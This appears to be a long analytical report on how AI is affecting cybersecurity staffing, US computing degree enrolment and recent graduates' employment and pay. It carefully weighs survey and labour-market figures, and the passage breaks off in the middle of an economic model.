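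Other answers in the SANS survey are much closer to Barracuda's. Only 39% of organisations said AI had led to no role reductions, and the other 61% named at least one affected role. But SANS also labels the chart of these answers as showing where AI is changing the mix of tasks, so some respondents may not have meant a reduction. SANS speakers told SC Media that a reduction could mean a layoff, a hiring freeze or a reshaped job. The 16% figure is also uncertain, because one of the report's charts shows 18%.

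The best-known SANS figure is that 74% of organisations see AI affecting the size or structure of their security teams. It measures the size of the effect, not whether teams grew or shrank. The most common answer among the 74% was a slight effect, chosen by 31% of all respondents, and only 4% called it extreme.

Neither survey measures how many jobs were lost. If 100 firms each had ten security staff and 56 of the firms cut one post each, 5.6% of the jobs would disappear. If those 56 firms cut five posts each, 28% would disappear, but Barracuda's headline figure would be 56% in both cases.

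Barracuda, which sells automated security tools, and SANS, which sells training and certificates, both gain from dramatic findings. The 56% result is better evidence that small reductions are common in mid-sized firms, and the 16% result is better evidence that few teams regard job cuts as one of AI's main effects. CyberEdge Group's *Four in Five IT Security Pros* (2026) measures fear of job loss instead. It reports that four in five of 1,200 security professionals think they may lose their jobs to AI, though most of them still have those jobs.

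### Are juniors losing more than seniors?

In Barracuda's worldwide results, the reductions were split evenly between entry-level and more senior posts. *AI cuts entry-level cyber jobs in Australian firms* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 45% of organisations in Australia had replaced or eliminated entry-level roles and 33% had replaced or eliminated senior roles. Since 64% reported some reduction, at least 14% must have cut at both levels. The Australian results come from only 200 respondents, so they are less certain than the global ones.

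Job cuts split evenly between junior and senior levels can still harm one level more. If a company cuts one of its two junior posts and one of its ten senior posts, it loses half of its junior jobs but only a tenth of its senior ones. SANS respondents most often named SOC and security analysts as the affected role (32%), followed by threat intelligence analysts (26%) and incident responders (22%). People often start their careers in these roles, but many experienced people hold them too.

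Employers seem to be turning towards more experienced workers, judging by job titles. In Cisco's G7 data, postings with a senior title grew by 65.0% year on year between October 2025 and March 2026, while those with a junior title grew by 5.9%. In the six months before that, senior postings had grown by 46.1% and junior ones had shrunk by 0.6%.

These percentages cover very little of the market, since 6.7% of postings had senior titles, 0.7% had junior titles, and 92.6% had neither. Senior postings still accounted for 30% to 46% of the total growth, depending on which year the 6.7% describes, and junior postings for almost none. Postings without either label grew by 5% to 7%, but the figures don't show how many of those jobs were open to beginners. Cisco used titles because many postings don't state the years of experience required, and it concedes that a title is partly marketing. An employer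 may add "senior" to attract better applicants to the same job.

SANS offers separate evidence that beginners face a crowded market. Only 4% of organisations said entry-level staff were the hardest to recruit, compared with 27% for people with over 15 years' experience. When Cisco asked security leaders to pick up to three things entry-level candidates lacked, 49% chose hands-on experience with AI agents, 48% technical depth and 45% skills such as communication. A beginner would have trouble getting experience with AI agents without already having a job.

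In ISC2's May survey, 56% of respondents said AI had reduced the need for entry-level roles and 53% said it was creating new entry-level opportunities, so at least 9% gave both answers. A new opening for someone who can supervise AI agents is little help to a graduate who expected to learn by sorting alerts. SANS calls the damage to the junior pipeline an emerging hypothesis, and says its data point to a change in how people build skills rather than to newcomers being shut out of the field.

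### Replacing the lost apprenticeship

Beginners who no longer sort alerts need another way to develop judgment. Cisco proposes that junior staff do basic tasks by hand in dedicated rotations and be the main reviewers of AI-generated work. It recommends that colleges run exercises in which students sort simulated alerts, review past incidents and supervise an AI agent that presents wrong answers as certain. SANS recommends mentoring and on-the-job rotations.

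If juniors are the main checkers, they may approve whatever the agent suggests, because spotting a plausible mistake usually takes more experience than doing the task. The manual rotations are meant to prevent this, but they take time that many teams lack. In the SANS survey, 60% of organisations named workload as their biggest barrier to training.

Some programmes already train people for security work. The University of the District of Columbia and Accenture, among others, run a paid 12-month apprenticeship, with 15 weeks of intensive training followed by nine months on Accenture's teams. Cisco runs a competition in which students solve security puzzles without step-by-step instructions. Singapore's cybersecurity agency has trained over 22,000 people since 2020, according to SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026).

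There is very little evidence that any of this gets beginners hired or makes them better analysts. Cisco says its list of programmes is illustrative, not an evaluation, and the Singapore figure counts people trained rather than people employed. The closest thing to a test is a 2025 study by Lira and colleagues, which Cisco cites, but it was about writing, not security work. People who practised with AI made less effort and still did better on later tests without it. A programme with more applicants than places could learn much more by choosing entrants at random and comparing their jobs two years later with those of the people it turned away.

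In an employer survey reported by IT-Online, 92% said they use internships, apprenticeships and similar schemes to recruit from under-represented groups, and 92% would pay for an employee's certificate, up from 73% a year earlier. A company with one intern counts towards the first figure, and the second applies only to people who already have a job. For job seekers, certificates seem to matter more than degrees. SANS, which sells certificates, found that 64% of organisations use them to verify skills, while academic degrees ranked last among hiring priorities at 17%. SecureWorld's *Cybersecurity Struggles to Stay Relevant in AI-Speed Landscape* reports that 91% of IT decision-makers prefer candidates with a certificate, so having one does little to set a candidate apart.

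### The new jobs and what they pay

An AI security engineer protects AI systems against attack, and an AI governance analyst sets the rules for using them. Cisco recommends naming a person for each AI agent who can say what the agent may access, which of its actions are irreversible, and who reviews its mistakes. An AI forensics expert examines training data, records of what users typed and logs of the model's answers, rather than the contents of a hard disk. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep such logs automatically, so these experts should have more evidence to examine.

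SANS found that 72% of organisations had created or filled at least one AI security role. About 34% had an AI or machine learning security specialist, 32% an AI security engineer and 30% an AI governance analyst. Shares this high can still mean few new jobs. If every organisation had 50 security staff and 32% appointed one AI security engineer, those engineers would make up about 0.6% of all security staff, and some of them would be existing staff with a new title.

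| Role | Number of postings | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| AI security engineer | about 2,400 | United States, January to September 2026 |
| AI or machine learning security engineer | over 2,500 | Job sites, on 21 March 2026 |
| AI forensics expert | 197 | G7, year to March 2026 |

CyberSN counted 2,400 postings for AI security engineers, 1% of its US security postings. Lee of SANS found slightly more on a single day, probably because he used a broader title and may have counted duplicates or jobs in other countries. The 197 forensics postings are those that also asked for AI skills, and Cisco treats them as a sign of an emerging role. SANS and Cisco give only percentages for AI governance analysts. In SecureWorld's article, 63% of leaders expect a surge in the need for AI oversight and governance roles, but their expectations are weaker evidence of demand than actual hiring.

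Regulation may be creating more specialist work than AI is. In the SANS survey, the share of organisations that needed specialists for new roles because of regulation rose from 23% to 53% in a year. SANS also reports that regulation affected hiring at 95% of organisations, up from 40%. The 95% figure is hard to believe, because 38% answered "no impact" when SANS asked which rules had affected their hiring.

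AI security hiring concentrates on testing AI systems by attacking them, directing AI agents in the security operations center (SOC), and governance, according to Geller's *AI security hiring focuses on red-teaming, SOC orchestration and governance* (2026). Cisco found that among G7 security postings that mention agents, 55% ask for automation in the programming language Python, 46% for writing prompts and managing the information a model receives, and 42% for securing AI models. A student who learns to program would therefore meet the most common requirement without taking a course in AI.

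The 14.9% pay premium for AI skills comes from advertised US salaries between October 2025 and March 2026. Cisco compared the median for security postings that ask for AI skills with the median for all security postings. The second group includes the AI postings, so the premium is slightly smaller than it would be against the remaining postings alone. Cisco also didn't adjust for seniority, so the figure doesn't show that a new graduate with AI skills would earn 14.9% more.

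## Are students changing what they study?

Fewer US students are taking computing degrees, which lead to many of the jobs where junior hiring has fallen most. Undergraduate enrolment in computing at four-year institutions fell by 8.1% in autumn 2025 and, according to preliminary figures, by a further 12.4% in autumn 2026. Some students have chosen related subjects instead, such as data science and engineering. Economists disagree about whether students are responding to AI in particular or to a bad job market for programmers.

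### How far has computing enrolment fallen?

The National Student Clearinghouse, a non-profit, collects records from institutions that account for 97% of enrolments at US degree-granting institutions. It groups most computing degrees under "computer and information sciences". The table draws mainly on the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026) and *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Each figure is the change from the same term a year earlier.

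| Computing students at | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2026 (preliminary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year institutions, undergraduate | −8.1% | −8.4% | −12.4% |
| Colleges that award mostly two-year degrees and some bachelor's | −3.6% | −9.3% | Not stated |
| Two-year colleges | −5.8% (preliminary) | −11.2% | −12.3% |
| Graduate level | −14.0% | Not stated | −10.4% |

The autumn 2025 and spring 2026 figures cover the same academic year, so they mostly reflect the same decline. The autumn 2026 figures show a new decline.

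The decline in computer science enrollment at four-year institutions barely changed over the winter, going from 8.1% in the autumn to 8.4%. Some news reports have mixed up the figures for different types of college. *Computer science enrollment is plunging* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) compared the 8.4% decline with a 3.6% decline the previous autumn, which suggests that the fall more than doubled in a few months. But the 3.6% applies only to colleges that award mostly two-year degrees.

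The National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026) puts undergraduate computing enrolment at four-year institutions at about 606,000 in autumn 2025, which implies about 659,000 the year before. If the preliminary 12.4% decline for autumn 2026 holds, enrolment is now about 531,000, a fifth lower than in 2024. That percentage may change slightly in the final report, due in January. The preliminary report for autumn 2025 covered only 49.4% of institutions, according to the Clearinghouse, and the steepest decline it showed was 15%, according to Higher Ed Dive. The final figure for that decline was 14.0%.

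Total undergraduate enrolment grew by 0.6% in autumn 2026, and enrolment in health degrees at four-year institutions grew by 6.2%.

Enrolment can change abruptly on a single campus. Computer science enrolment at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville rose from 291 students in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell to 555 a year later, according to MarketWatch (2026). Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computer science majors in the final year and 34 in the year below.

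A change in what students choose shows up in new enrolment before total enrolment, because the total includes people who chose their subject years ago. The Computing Research Association's *Bachelor's Programs*, part of an annual survey of university computing departments, tracks 83 departments that have reported every year since 2020. In those departments, the number of new computer science majors fell by 12.9% in 2025, from 23,712 to 20,664, while total computer science enrolment fell by 4.1%, to 122,555.

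The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports new majors for 2025–26 but total enrollment for 2024–25, so the total doesn't yet include the smaller intake. If students take four years to finish a degree, each intake is about a quarter of the total, so one that is 12.9% smaller lowers the total by only about 3% in its first year. These departments also awarded a record 32,266 computer science degrees in 2025, and the total will keep shrinking as the large classes of the early 2020s graduate.

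Both numbers remain above their 2020 levels, by 19% for new majors and 27.7% for the total. The 83 departments are mostly at large research universities, so the pattern may differ at smaller colleges.

### Students who moved to other technical degrees

The drop at four-year institutions in autumn 2025 was about 54,000 students. Ovide and Van Dam (2026), in *The hottest college major hit a wall. What happened?*, looked for subjects that gained students at the same time. Enrolment in data science and data analytics had passed 35,000, up from a few hundred in 2020. The National Student Clearinghouse's figure is nearly 80,000 because it also counts graduate students.

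Data degrees can't have absorbed most of the 54,000 missing computing students. They added about 7,000 students a year on average between 2020 and 2025. Even if they had added twice that many in the last year, that would be only about a quarter of the missing students.

Engineering is a more likely destination for students turning away from computing. Its undergraduate enrolment grew by 7.3% in autumn 2025, with mechanical engineering up 11% and electrical engineering up 14%. Michael Leamy, who chairs mechanical engineering at the University of Vermont, told Ovide and Van Dam that applications there had risen by more than 20% in two years, while applications to computer science had fallen by more than half. But enrolment totals don't track individual students, so they can't show how many of the new engineering students would otherwise have studied computing.

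Universities are also adding degrees in AI. TechCrunch's *The great computer science exodus (and where students are going instead)* lists new ones at the University of Southern California, Columbia, Pace and New Mexico State. In a Computing Research Association survey of 130 institutions, 62% reported that undergraduate computing enrolment had fallen in autumn 2025. But AI majors grew at 56% of institutions and cybersecurity majors at 58%, according to Built In's *The Computer Science Degree is Losing Its Luster*. These percentages count institutions, not students, so a cybersecurity degree that grew from 20 students to 30 would count as much as a computer science degree that lost 300.

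The most quoted example is the University of California, which had 12,652 computer science majors in 2025, 6% fewer than a year earlier, after a 3% drop in 2024. GovTech's *CS Majors Decline at UC for First Time Since Early 2000s* reports that San Diego was the only campus without a decline and the only one with an AI major. Over two years, a fifth of applications to San Diego's computer science department were for the AI major.

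One campus is weak evidence that AI degrees attract students who would otherwise have left computing. San Diego may differ from the other campuses in ways besides having an AI major, and the department limited the size of the major's first classes. Some of the major's applicants would probably have applied for computer science if it hadn't existed.

An analysis by Revelio Labs, a labour-market data company, gives another reason for doubt. It groups together computer science, software engineering, information technology, cybersecurity and data science, and finds that they account for most of the decline in the share of students in science and technology. The newer degrees have grown from a small base, but not enough to offset losses in the older ones.

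Some students now learn about AI without taking a computing degree, so the Clearinghouse figures don't count them as computing students. The University of Florida offers more than 200 AI-related courses and says that 71% of its spring 2026 graduates took at least one, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Fortune (2026) describes growing interest in AI-assisted coding among students outside computing, including music majors.

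However, The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years* reports that computer science course sign-ups also fell in 2025–26, based on Stanford economist Jacob Light's analysis of more than 50 million course sections. If students were only replacing the major with a few computer science courses, sign-ups should have held up better.

### How classification codes hide or create a shift

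US colleges report each degree under a code from a federal list, the Classification of Instructional Programs. In 2020 the list gained separate codes for data science and data analytics, which it classifies as interdisciplinary subjects rather than computing.

Suppose 100 of a university's 1,000 computer science students choose a new data science degree, which is reported outside computing. The university's computing enrolment falls by 10%, although those 100 may take nearly the same courses as before. If they instead choose a new AI degree that is reported under computing, total computing enrolment stays at 1,000, but the count for the "computer science" code still falls by 10%. According to Built In, that code fell by 11.2% in 2025 and computing as a whole fell by 8.1%. Moves between computing degrees may be part of the reason for the difference.

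New codes for fields of study can also exaggerate growth. Before 2020, some of the 35,000 data students would probably have been counted under computer science or statistics, so part of the increase from a few hundred is relabelling.

The University of California has examples of both problems. Computer science numbers at UC Merced fell in 2025 after the campus created a separate electrical engineering major, according to TechSpot. Berkeley's count of computer science majors leaves out data science and a combined degree in electrical engineering and computer science. A spokesperson told the San Francisco Chronicle (republished by GovTech) that applications to the three majors together had fallen only slightly since their 2023 peak. Berkeley had also changed its rules for declaring the computer science major because it was short of space, so some of the decline there may reflect fewer places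 rather than less interest.

The Computing Research Association's survey also hints at movement within computing. Newly admitted bachelor's majors rose by 1.2%, to 39,313, across all the computing fields it covers, even though new computer science majors fell by 12.9%, or about 3,000, in the 83 long-standing departments. If the wider count includes all those departments, other degrees and other departments must have gained about 3,500 new majors. The survey data don't show how much of that gain came from students changing subject and how much from different universities growing.

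### Are students avoiding the degrees most exposed to AI?

Goldman Sachs analysts concluded in June 2026 that students are moving away from majors that AI threatens, but Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, found no general move away from degrees exposed to AI.

Both teams identified the jobs that graduates of each degree take, then gave the degree the average AI score of those jobs. If 60% of a degree's graduates work in jobs that score 0.7 and 40% in jobs that score 0.2, the degree scores 0.5. They then checked whether degrees with higher scores had lost students. *College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the bank's analysis.

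| | Goldman Sachs | Economic Innovation Group |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees | More than 180 majors | 39 groups of degrees |
| Graduates' jobs | 2022–24 | 2009–19 |
| AI score | Risk that AI automates the job | Beta, which counts any task AI could speed up |
| Engineering | Less exposed | Highly exposed |
| Main comparison | 2025–26 with the year before | 2025 with 2017 |
| Result | Computer science and programming each down over 10%, health care and engineering up about 3% | Enrolment in the most exposed degrees up 8% |

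Much of the disagreement comes from engineering, which is growing. That growth is evidence that students are moving away from risk if engineering is fairly safe, as in the bank's analysis, but evidence against it if engineering is highly exposed, as on Eckhardt and Goldschlag's score. A high beta doesn't mean that AI will replace engineers, so it gives students little reason to avoid the subject.

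The 8% rise since 2017 is also weak evidence of AI's effect, because computing enrolment was growing for most of that time. Eckhardt and Goldschlag's comparison of 2024 with 2025 is more relevant. They estimated that enrolment grew by 17.17 percentage points less in a fully exposed degree than in an unexposed one, with a standard error of 8.97. A degree that scored 0.1 higher on AI exposure would therefore have grown about 1.7 points less. Plausible values range from a gap of about 35 points to no gap, so the result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

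Eckhardt and Goldschlag's estimate points in the same direction as the bank's. The bank's analysts compared over 180 majors instead of 39 groups, which may have given them enough detail to detect a pattern that Eckhardt and Goldschlag could only suspect. The analysts found no such pattern in the years before 2024–25.

However, several exposed subjects have grown. Business enrolment rose between 2024 and 2025, although Eckhardt and Goldschlag rate the subject as highly exposed. Data science has also grown, although the bank ranks the closely related subject of statistics among the majors most at risk. The evidence that students are moving away from programming is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they are avoiding exposed degrees in general.

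Students would also find it difficult to avoid degrees exposed to AI. Light (2026), in *How exposed is higher education to Artificial Intelligence?*, compared course descriptions at more than 1,000 US colleges with the text of patents and found that what colleges teach overlaps more with AI than with earlier technologies.

### Visas, crowding and pay

A drop in international students explains some of the decline. Matthew Holsapple, who directs research at the Clearinghouse, named it as a cause alongside AI, according to Michigan Public (2026). US policies have made student visas harder to get, and the number of international graduate students fell by 5.9% in autumn 2025. The Computing Research Association reported a 26% drop in computer science master's students and blamed it partly on visa and immigration problems.

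Quinn (2026) reports in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* that new full-time graduate enrolment across science, engineering and health fell by about 10% that year, so part of the graduate decline in computing isn't specific to the subject. But visas don't explain the undergraduate decline in computing, because the number of international undergraduates rose by 3.2% in autumn 2025.

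Students may also be reacting to changes in pay and hiring, whatever the cause of those changes. Revelio Labs found that majors whose graduates' pay advantage grew between 2020 and 2024 gained a larger share of students, while those whose advantage shrank tended to lose share. Pierfrancesco Mei, an economist at Goldman Sachs, said students have historically taken a few years to respond to the job market, but that publicity about AI may have sped up their response. A student who avoids computing because last year's graduates struggled would appear in Goldman's data as avoiding AI, even if high interest rates caused their struggles.

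Competition for places also affects what students choose. Gavin O'Malley, a first-year student at Rice University, told Ovide and Van Dam that he chose mechanical engineering mainly because the strongest students at his high school were all applying for computer science.

Engineering and health were also gaining students before AI could have had much influence. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences found that enrolment in the humanities and general liberal arts fell by 17% between 2020 and 2025, while business, engineering, natural sciences and health reached their highest levels in eleven years. Some of the apparent response to AI may be part of a longer shift towards degrees that lead to a particular job.

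Evidence from other countries could help separate these causes, since US visa rules wouldn't affect a student in Britain or China. The comparison would need care, though, because British applicants usually choose their subject before university, so a change of mind shows up mainly in new admissions. In China, the education ministry approves new degrees, so growth in AI degrees partly reflects government policy.

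### What students say about AI

In October 2025, the polling company Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, a charity that promotes higher education, surveyed 3,801 US students taking associate (two-year) or bachelor's degrees. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* gives the results:

| Students | Had thought at least a fair amount about changing their studies because of AI | Had changed major because of AI |
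|---|---|---|
| All | 47% | 16% |
| Men | 60% | 21% |
| Women | 38% | 12% |
| Technology | 70% | 25% |
| Vocational subjects | 71% | 26% |

Both Lichtenberg and the Economic Innovation Group quote 42% instead of 47%, because that is the figure for bachelor's students alone.

The survey shows that many students are worried, but not whether they moved toward or away from fields exposed to AI. As Eckhardt and Goldschlag point out, one student might leave an exposed field to escape AI while another joins it to learn how to use AI. Even the 25% figure for technology students is ambiguous, because it would include people who had switched into technology if the survey recorded each person's current field.

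People also tend to cite AI as a reason when a survey asks specifically about it. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025) asked 80 high-school students whether they had considered studying computing. About 22 said they had considered it but no longer did, but only about 8 said generative AI had a negative influence on their choice, and about 9 said it had a positive one. The sample is too small for precise estimates, but it suggests that most of those who dropped the idea had other reasons.

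*Adapting to AI* (Chuan, 2026) is a registered plan for an experiment that could measure the effect of information about AI more directly. It will involve 3,000 undergraduates at a large US state university. Half of them, chosen at random, will explore a chart that ranks occupations by AI exposure and talk to a chatbot about it. The other half will see the same occupations sorted alphabetically and use a chatbot that gives general career advice. The researchers will then follow the students' course choices, majors, graduation and jobs. The project runs until 2036.

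The researchers expect to detect effects as small as 0.072 standard deviations. If 10% of students would normally choose a computing major, that is a change of about two percentage points, though the experiment would detect an effect that small only about half the time. It can't show what caused the national decline, because students in both groups will already have heard a lot about AI. It will measure whether detailed information changes their plans further.

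### The fall after the dot-com crash

Computing enrolment has fallen this sharply before. After technology shares crashed in 2000 and many internet companies failed, the number of new computer science majors fell from 15,958 in autumn 2000 to 7,915 in autumn 2007 (Schaffhauser, 2008, *Further Declines in Computer Science, but Turnaround May Be on the Horizon*). The figures come from the Computing Research Association's survey, which then covered 170 doctorate-granting universities.

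That was an average decline of about 9.5% a year for seven years. The 12.9% drop in 2025 is steeper, but it covers only one year so far. The earlier slump also shows that the number of new majors can halve for reasons unrelated to AI, so the size of the current decline isn't evidence that AI caused it.

Computing enrolment has recovered from earlier slumps, including one in the late 1980s. The National Academies' *Assessing and Responding to the Growth of Computer Science Undergraduate Enrollments* (2018) found that computing degrees had risen significantly since 2008, and Ovide and Van Dam report that four-year computer science degrees grew about fivefold between 2008 and 2024. Tom Cortina, an associate dean at Carnegie Mellon University's school of computer science, told Ovide and Van Dam he was optimistic that the current fall was "just a dip".

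The comparison is reassuring only if employers again need many beginners. After 2008, technology was one of the few US industries that still looked promising, and companies needed more programmers to expand. If AI agents keep taking over the tasks that companies used to give junior programmers, the industry could grow again without hiring as many graduates.

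## Which graduates are finding work?

US computing graduates have some of the highest unemployment of any subject, but also some of the highest pay. Nurses and most teachers find work easily, though teachers earn much less. Many humanities graduates have jobs that don't require a degree. The most detailed figures are for 2024, when few employers were using AI agents.

### Unemployment, underemployment and pay by subject

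The New York Fed's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates*, an online data series, tracks people aged 22 to 27 who have at least a bachelor's degree and are no longer studying. Their unemployment rate was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in more than a year, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). It was 3.6% in March 2019.

Underemployment rose slightly, to 42.5%. The New York Fed (2026) counts graduates as underemployed if fewer than half of the people doing their job consider a bachelor's degree necessary. A graduate who manages a shop counts as underemployed regardless of pay.

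The figures for each subject come from a larger Census Bureau survey, and the latest release, from February 2026, covers 2024. *Highest-Paying College Degrees In 2026* (Farrington, 2026) compares that survey's 7.0% unemployment rate for computer science with the current 5.2% for all recent graduates, but the two numbers come from different surveys and are almost two years apart.

Computer science graduates had the fifth-highest unemployment rate among 73 subjects, according to Ngo (2026) in *US's computer science grads face 5th-highest unemployment rate*. Anthropology had the highest rate, at 7.9%, followed by computer engineering at 7.8%. In *These college majors have the highest earning potential and lowest unemployment rates*, CBS News also lists information systems among the technology subjects whose graduates face a harder market, and attributes this to over-hiring during the pandemic.

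The technology news site Techstrong.it points out that philosophy graduates had a lower unemployment rate than computer scientists, at 5.1%. But they had much more trouble finding graduate jobs:

| Out of 100 graduates working or looking for work, 2024 | Computer science | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | 7 | 5 |
| In a job that doesn't usually need a degree | 18 | 45 |
| In a job that does | 75 | 50 |
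| Median early-career pay | $87,000 | $52,000 |

Philosophy graduates' unemployment advantage over computer science graduates is also shrinking. The previous year's rates were 3.2% for philosophy and 6.1% for computer science, according to Entrepreneur's *These Are the College Majors With the Lowest Unemployment Rates*, so unemployment rose more among philosophy graduates. Few people study philosophy, so its rate may vary a lot from year to year. Underemployment is worse in some vocational and arts subjects, at nearly 66% in criminal justice and nearly 64% in performing arts, according to CBS News.

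Encoura, a company that advises colleges on recruiting students, scored subjects out of ten on the same three outcomes, with ten the best:

| Subject | Unemployment | Underemployment | Early-career pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Special education | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Industrial engineering | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Computer science | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Computer engineering | 1 | 10 | 10 |

UDLAP's *The 13 college majors with the highest unemployment* reports that early childhood education has one of the higher unemployment rates, while other education degrees have some of the lowest.

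### Why unemployment and pay can both be high

Median pay covers only people with full-time jobs, so unemployed graduates don't lower it. If 93 graduates in a subject earn $87,000 and seven earn nothing, the median is still $87,000.

Graduates with well-paid prospects also have more reason to keep looking. Suppose a computer science graduate and a philosophy graduate each turn down a $45,000 job outside their field and search for six more months, giving up $22,500 in pay. The computer scientist makes up the loss in a little over six months if she then finds a job at $87,000, while the philosopher needs more than three years if she finds one at $52,000. The Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* suggests that some graduates with AI-exposed degrees may be holding out in this way.

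A nursing degree leads mainly to one job, and employers want more nurses. More than 75% of young nursing graduates work as nurses, according to NOTUS's *Which College Majors Have the Best (and Worst) Career Paths?*. A computing degree leads to many occupations, but AI could affect several of them at once.

Typical pay can rise when employers hire fewer people. If they turn away weaker candidates, who would have earned less, median pay among those they hire goes up without anyone getting a raise. Median early-career pay in computer science rose from $80,000 to $87,000 between the last two releases, while unemployment also rose. General wage growth explains some of that increase, and this selection could explain some of the rest.

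### New graduates did worse than the averages show

The 2024 figures cover everyone aged 22 to 27, including people hired in the 2021 boom. Figures for each new graduating class are less reassuring.

In *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, Orr, Tucker and Warren linked graduation records to employment and earnings records. They scored each subject by the AI exposure of the jobs its graduates used to take, then sorted them into ten groups. After ChatGPT's release, the share of graduates in the most exposed group with any job straight after graduation fell by 5 percentage points relative to less exposed subjects. Their earnings fell by 13%.

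The records cover every kind of job, so they include computing graduates who end up in a café. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, quotes the researchers' finding that employment moved from information and professional services towards shops, hotels and restaurants. The losses shrank as graduates gained experience, and more of them switched jobs, which suggests that some took a poor first job and then moved up. The graduates still hadn't fully recovered by the end of the data.

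In *Graduation Disruption*, McClure (2026) plotted the paper's results for each subject. Employment fell between 2022 and 2024 for every subject with an exposure score more than one standard deviation above average. It also fell for some less exposed subjects, including intercultural and international studies, so AI can't be the only cause. Hill also points out that earnings in the most exposed group were already slipping before ChatGPT.

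Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, likened the market for computer science graduates to a major recession. The loss is similar in size to that of a large recession, which has typically cut graduates' first-year earnings by about 10%. But in those recessions, graduates in well-paid subjects lost less than others. This time the losses are largest in the subjects most exposed to AI, which are also the best paid according to the Economic Innovation Group's figures. A general slump wouldn't easily produce that pattern, though a slump in technology hiring could.

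The Economic Innovation Group found much less disruption. The share of young computer science graduates working in computing and mathematical occupations fell by less than a percentage point from before the pandemic to 2023–24. But the sample includes people who graduated up to five years earlier, most of whom were already established, so the study could miss trouble among the newest graduates.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates as a whole in June, July and August 2026. They studied people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree and compared 2026 only with earlier summers, because unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year. The result held when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't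 actively looking.

A loss confined to a few subjects could be too small for that study to detect. If the most exposed group contains a tenth of all graduates, a 5-point fall in its employment lowers the overall rate by only half a point. The study is stronger evidence against a general collapse in graduate hiring. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, also finds that AI exposure doesn't appear to be driving the weak job market. It adds that underemployment among recent graduates has risen only slightly in three years and is still lower than in 2017.

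Averages also don't show how long a search can take. Irene Chang, who graduated from Georgia Tech in industrial and systems engineering in May 2026, told NPR (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that she had sent about 450 applications, mostly for data analyst jobs, which had led to about 19 interviews and no offers.

### Do courses that overlap with AI hurt graduates?

If AI has made skills such as writing and coding less valuable, graduates who spent more time learning them should do worse. Frank and colleagues, whose timing results cast doubt on whether AI caused the slump, tested this using 3 million US course syllabi.

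The researchers measured how closely each syllabus's learning objectives resembled the tasks in O\*NET, giving more weight to tasks that a language model could speed up. An objective such as "write clear technical documentation" would score higher than "handle laboratory chemicals safely". They then gave each graduate the average score for their university, subject and graduation year. The score measures how much a course overlaps with what AI can do, so a high score doesn't mean that students learned to use AI.

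The researchers combined these scores with LinkedIn profiles for 1.26 million graduates. Before ChatGPT, the scores had almost no relationship with pay or the time it took to find a job. Afterwards, graduates who scored one standard deviation higher found jobs slightly faster, with searches about 0.019 standard deviations shorter. Even if the standard deviation of search times were as long as ten months, the difference would be less than six days.

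The pay result is harder to interpret. Frank and colleagues report higher first pay for these graduates when they entered highly exposed occupations. The table shows what their coefficients imply for a graduate whose courses scored one standard deviation higher, in standard deviations of (log) pay:

| First job | Started before ChatGPT | Started after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| In an occupation with average AI exposure | −0.001 | +0.003 |
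| In a highly exposed occupation (one standard deviation above average) | −0.020 | −0.005 |

In occupations highly exposed to AI, a small pay penalty became smaller. The more exposed jobs also lost much of their pay advantage. Before ChatGPT, a job one standard deviation more exposed paid 0.089 standard deviations more, and afterwards it paid 0.027 more.

The data have several other weaknesses:

- **Old syllabi.** The latest are from 2017, so the researchers gave a 2024 graduate the courses that her department taught between 2014 and 2017.
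- **Estimated salaries.** Revelio Labs, which supplied the profiles, estimates pay from details such as job title, employer and location. Frank and colleagues couldn't check these estimates against real pay, and one of them works for Revelio.
- **Missing graduates.** The study leaves out anyone without a LinkedIn profile and anyone who didn't find a job within three years.
- **Early cut-off.** The job records end in December 2024, before most companies had begun using AI agents.
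- **Students' own choices.** Stronger students may choose universities and subjects with higher scores, and would probably find jobs faster anyway.

The researchers had grouped graduates by whether their first job began before or after ChatGPT's release, so people who searched for longer were more likely to fall in the "after" group. To test whether this affected the results, they regrouped people by graduation year. Higher scores still went with shorter searches, but the extra advantage in highly exposed jobs disappeared.

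The study is weak evidence that exposed courses help graduates, but fair evidence that they hadn't become a serious handicap by 2024. This is compatible with the 19% shortfall in young workers' employment in exposed occupations, because Frank and colleagues compared graduates who had found jobs, while the payroll study counted how many young people were employed. Employers could hire fewer graduates and still prefer those who can write and code well.

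### The lag between choosing a subject and graduating

Students choose a subject years before they look for work in it. Most computer science students who graduated in 2025 and 2026 enrolled in 2021 and 2022, when employers were advertising record numbers of developer jobs. Students who avoid computer science because of today's job market will mostly graduate around 2030.

The cobweb model, which Richard Freeman applied to American engineers in the 1970s, describes how pay and enrollment rise and fall in cycles. High pay attracts many students. When they graduate together, pay falls, so fewer people choose the subject. A few years later graduates are scarce and pay rises again.

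Suppose starting pay, w, depends on the number of graduates, g:

w = 160 − 0.6g

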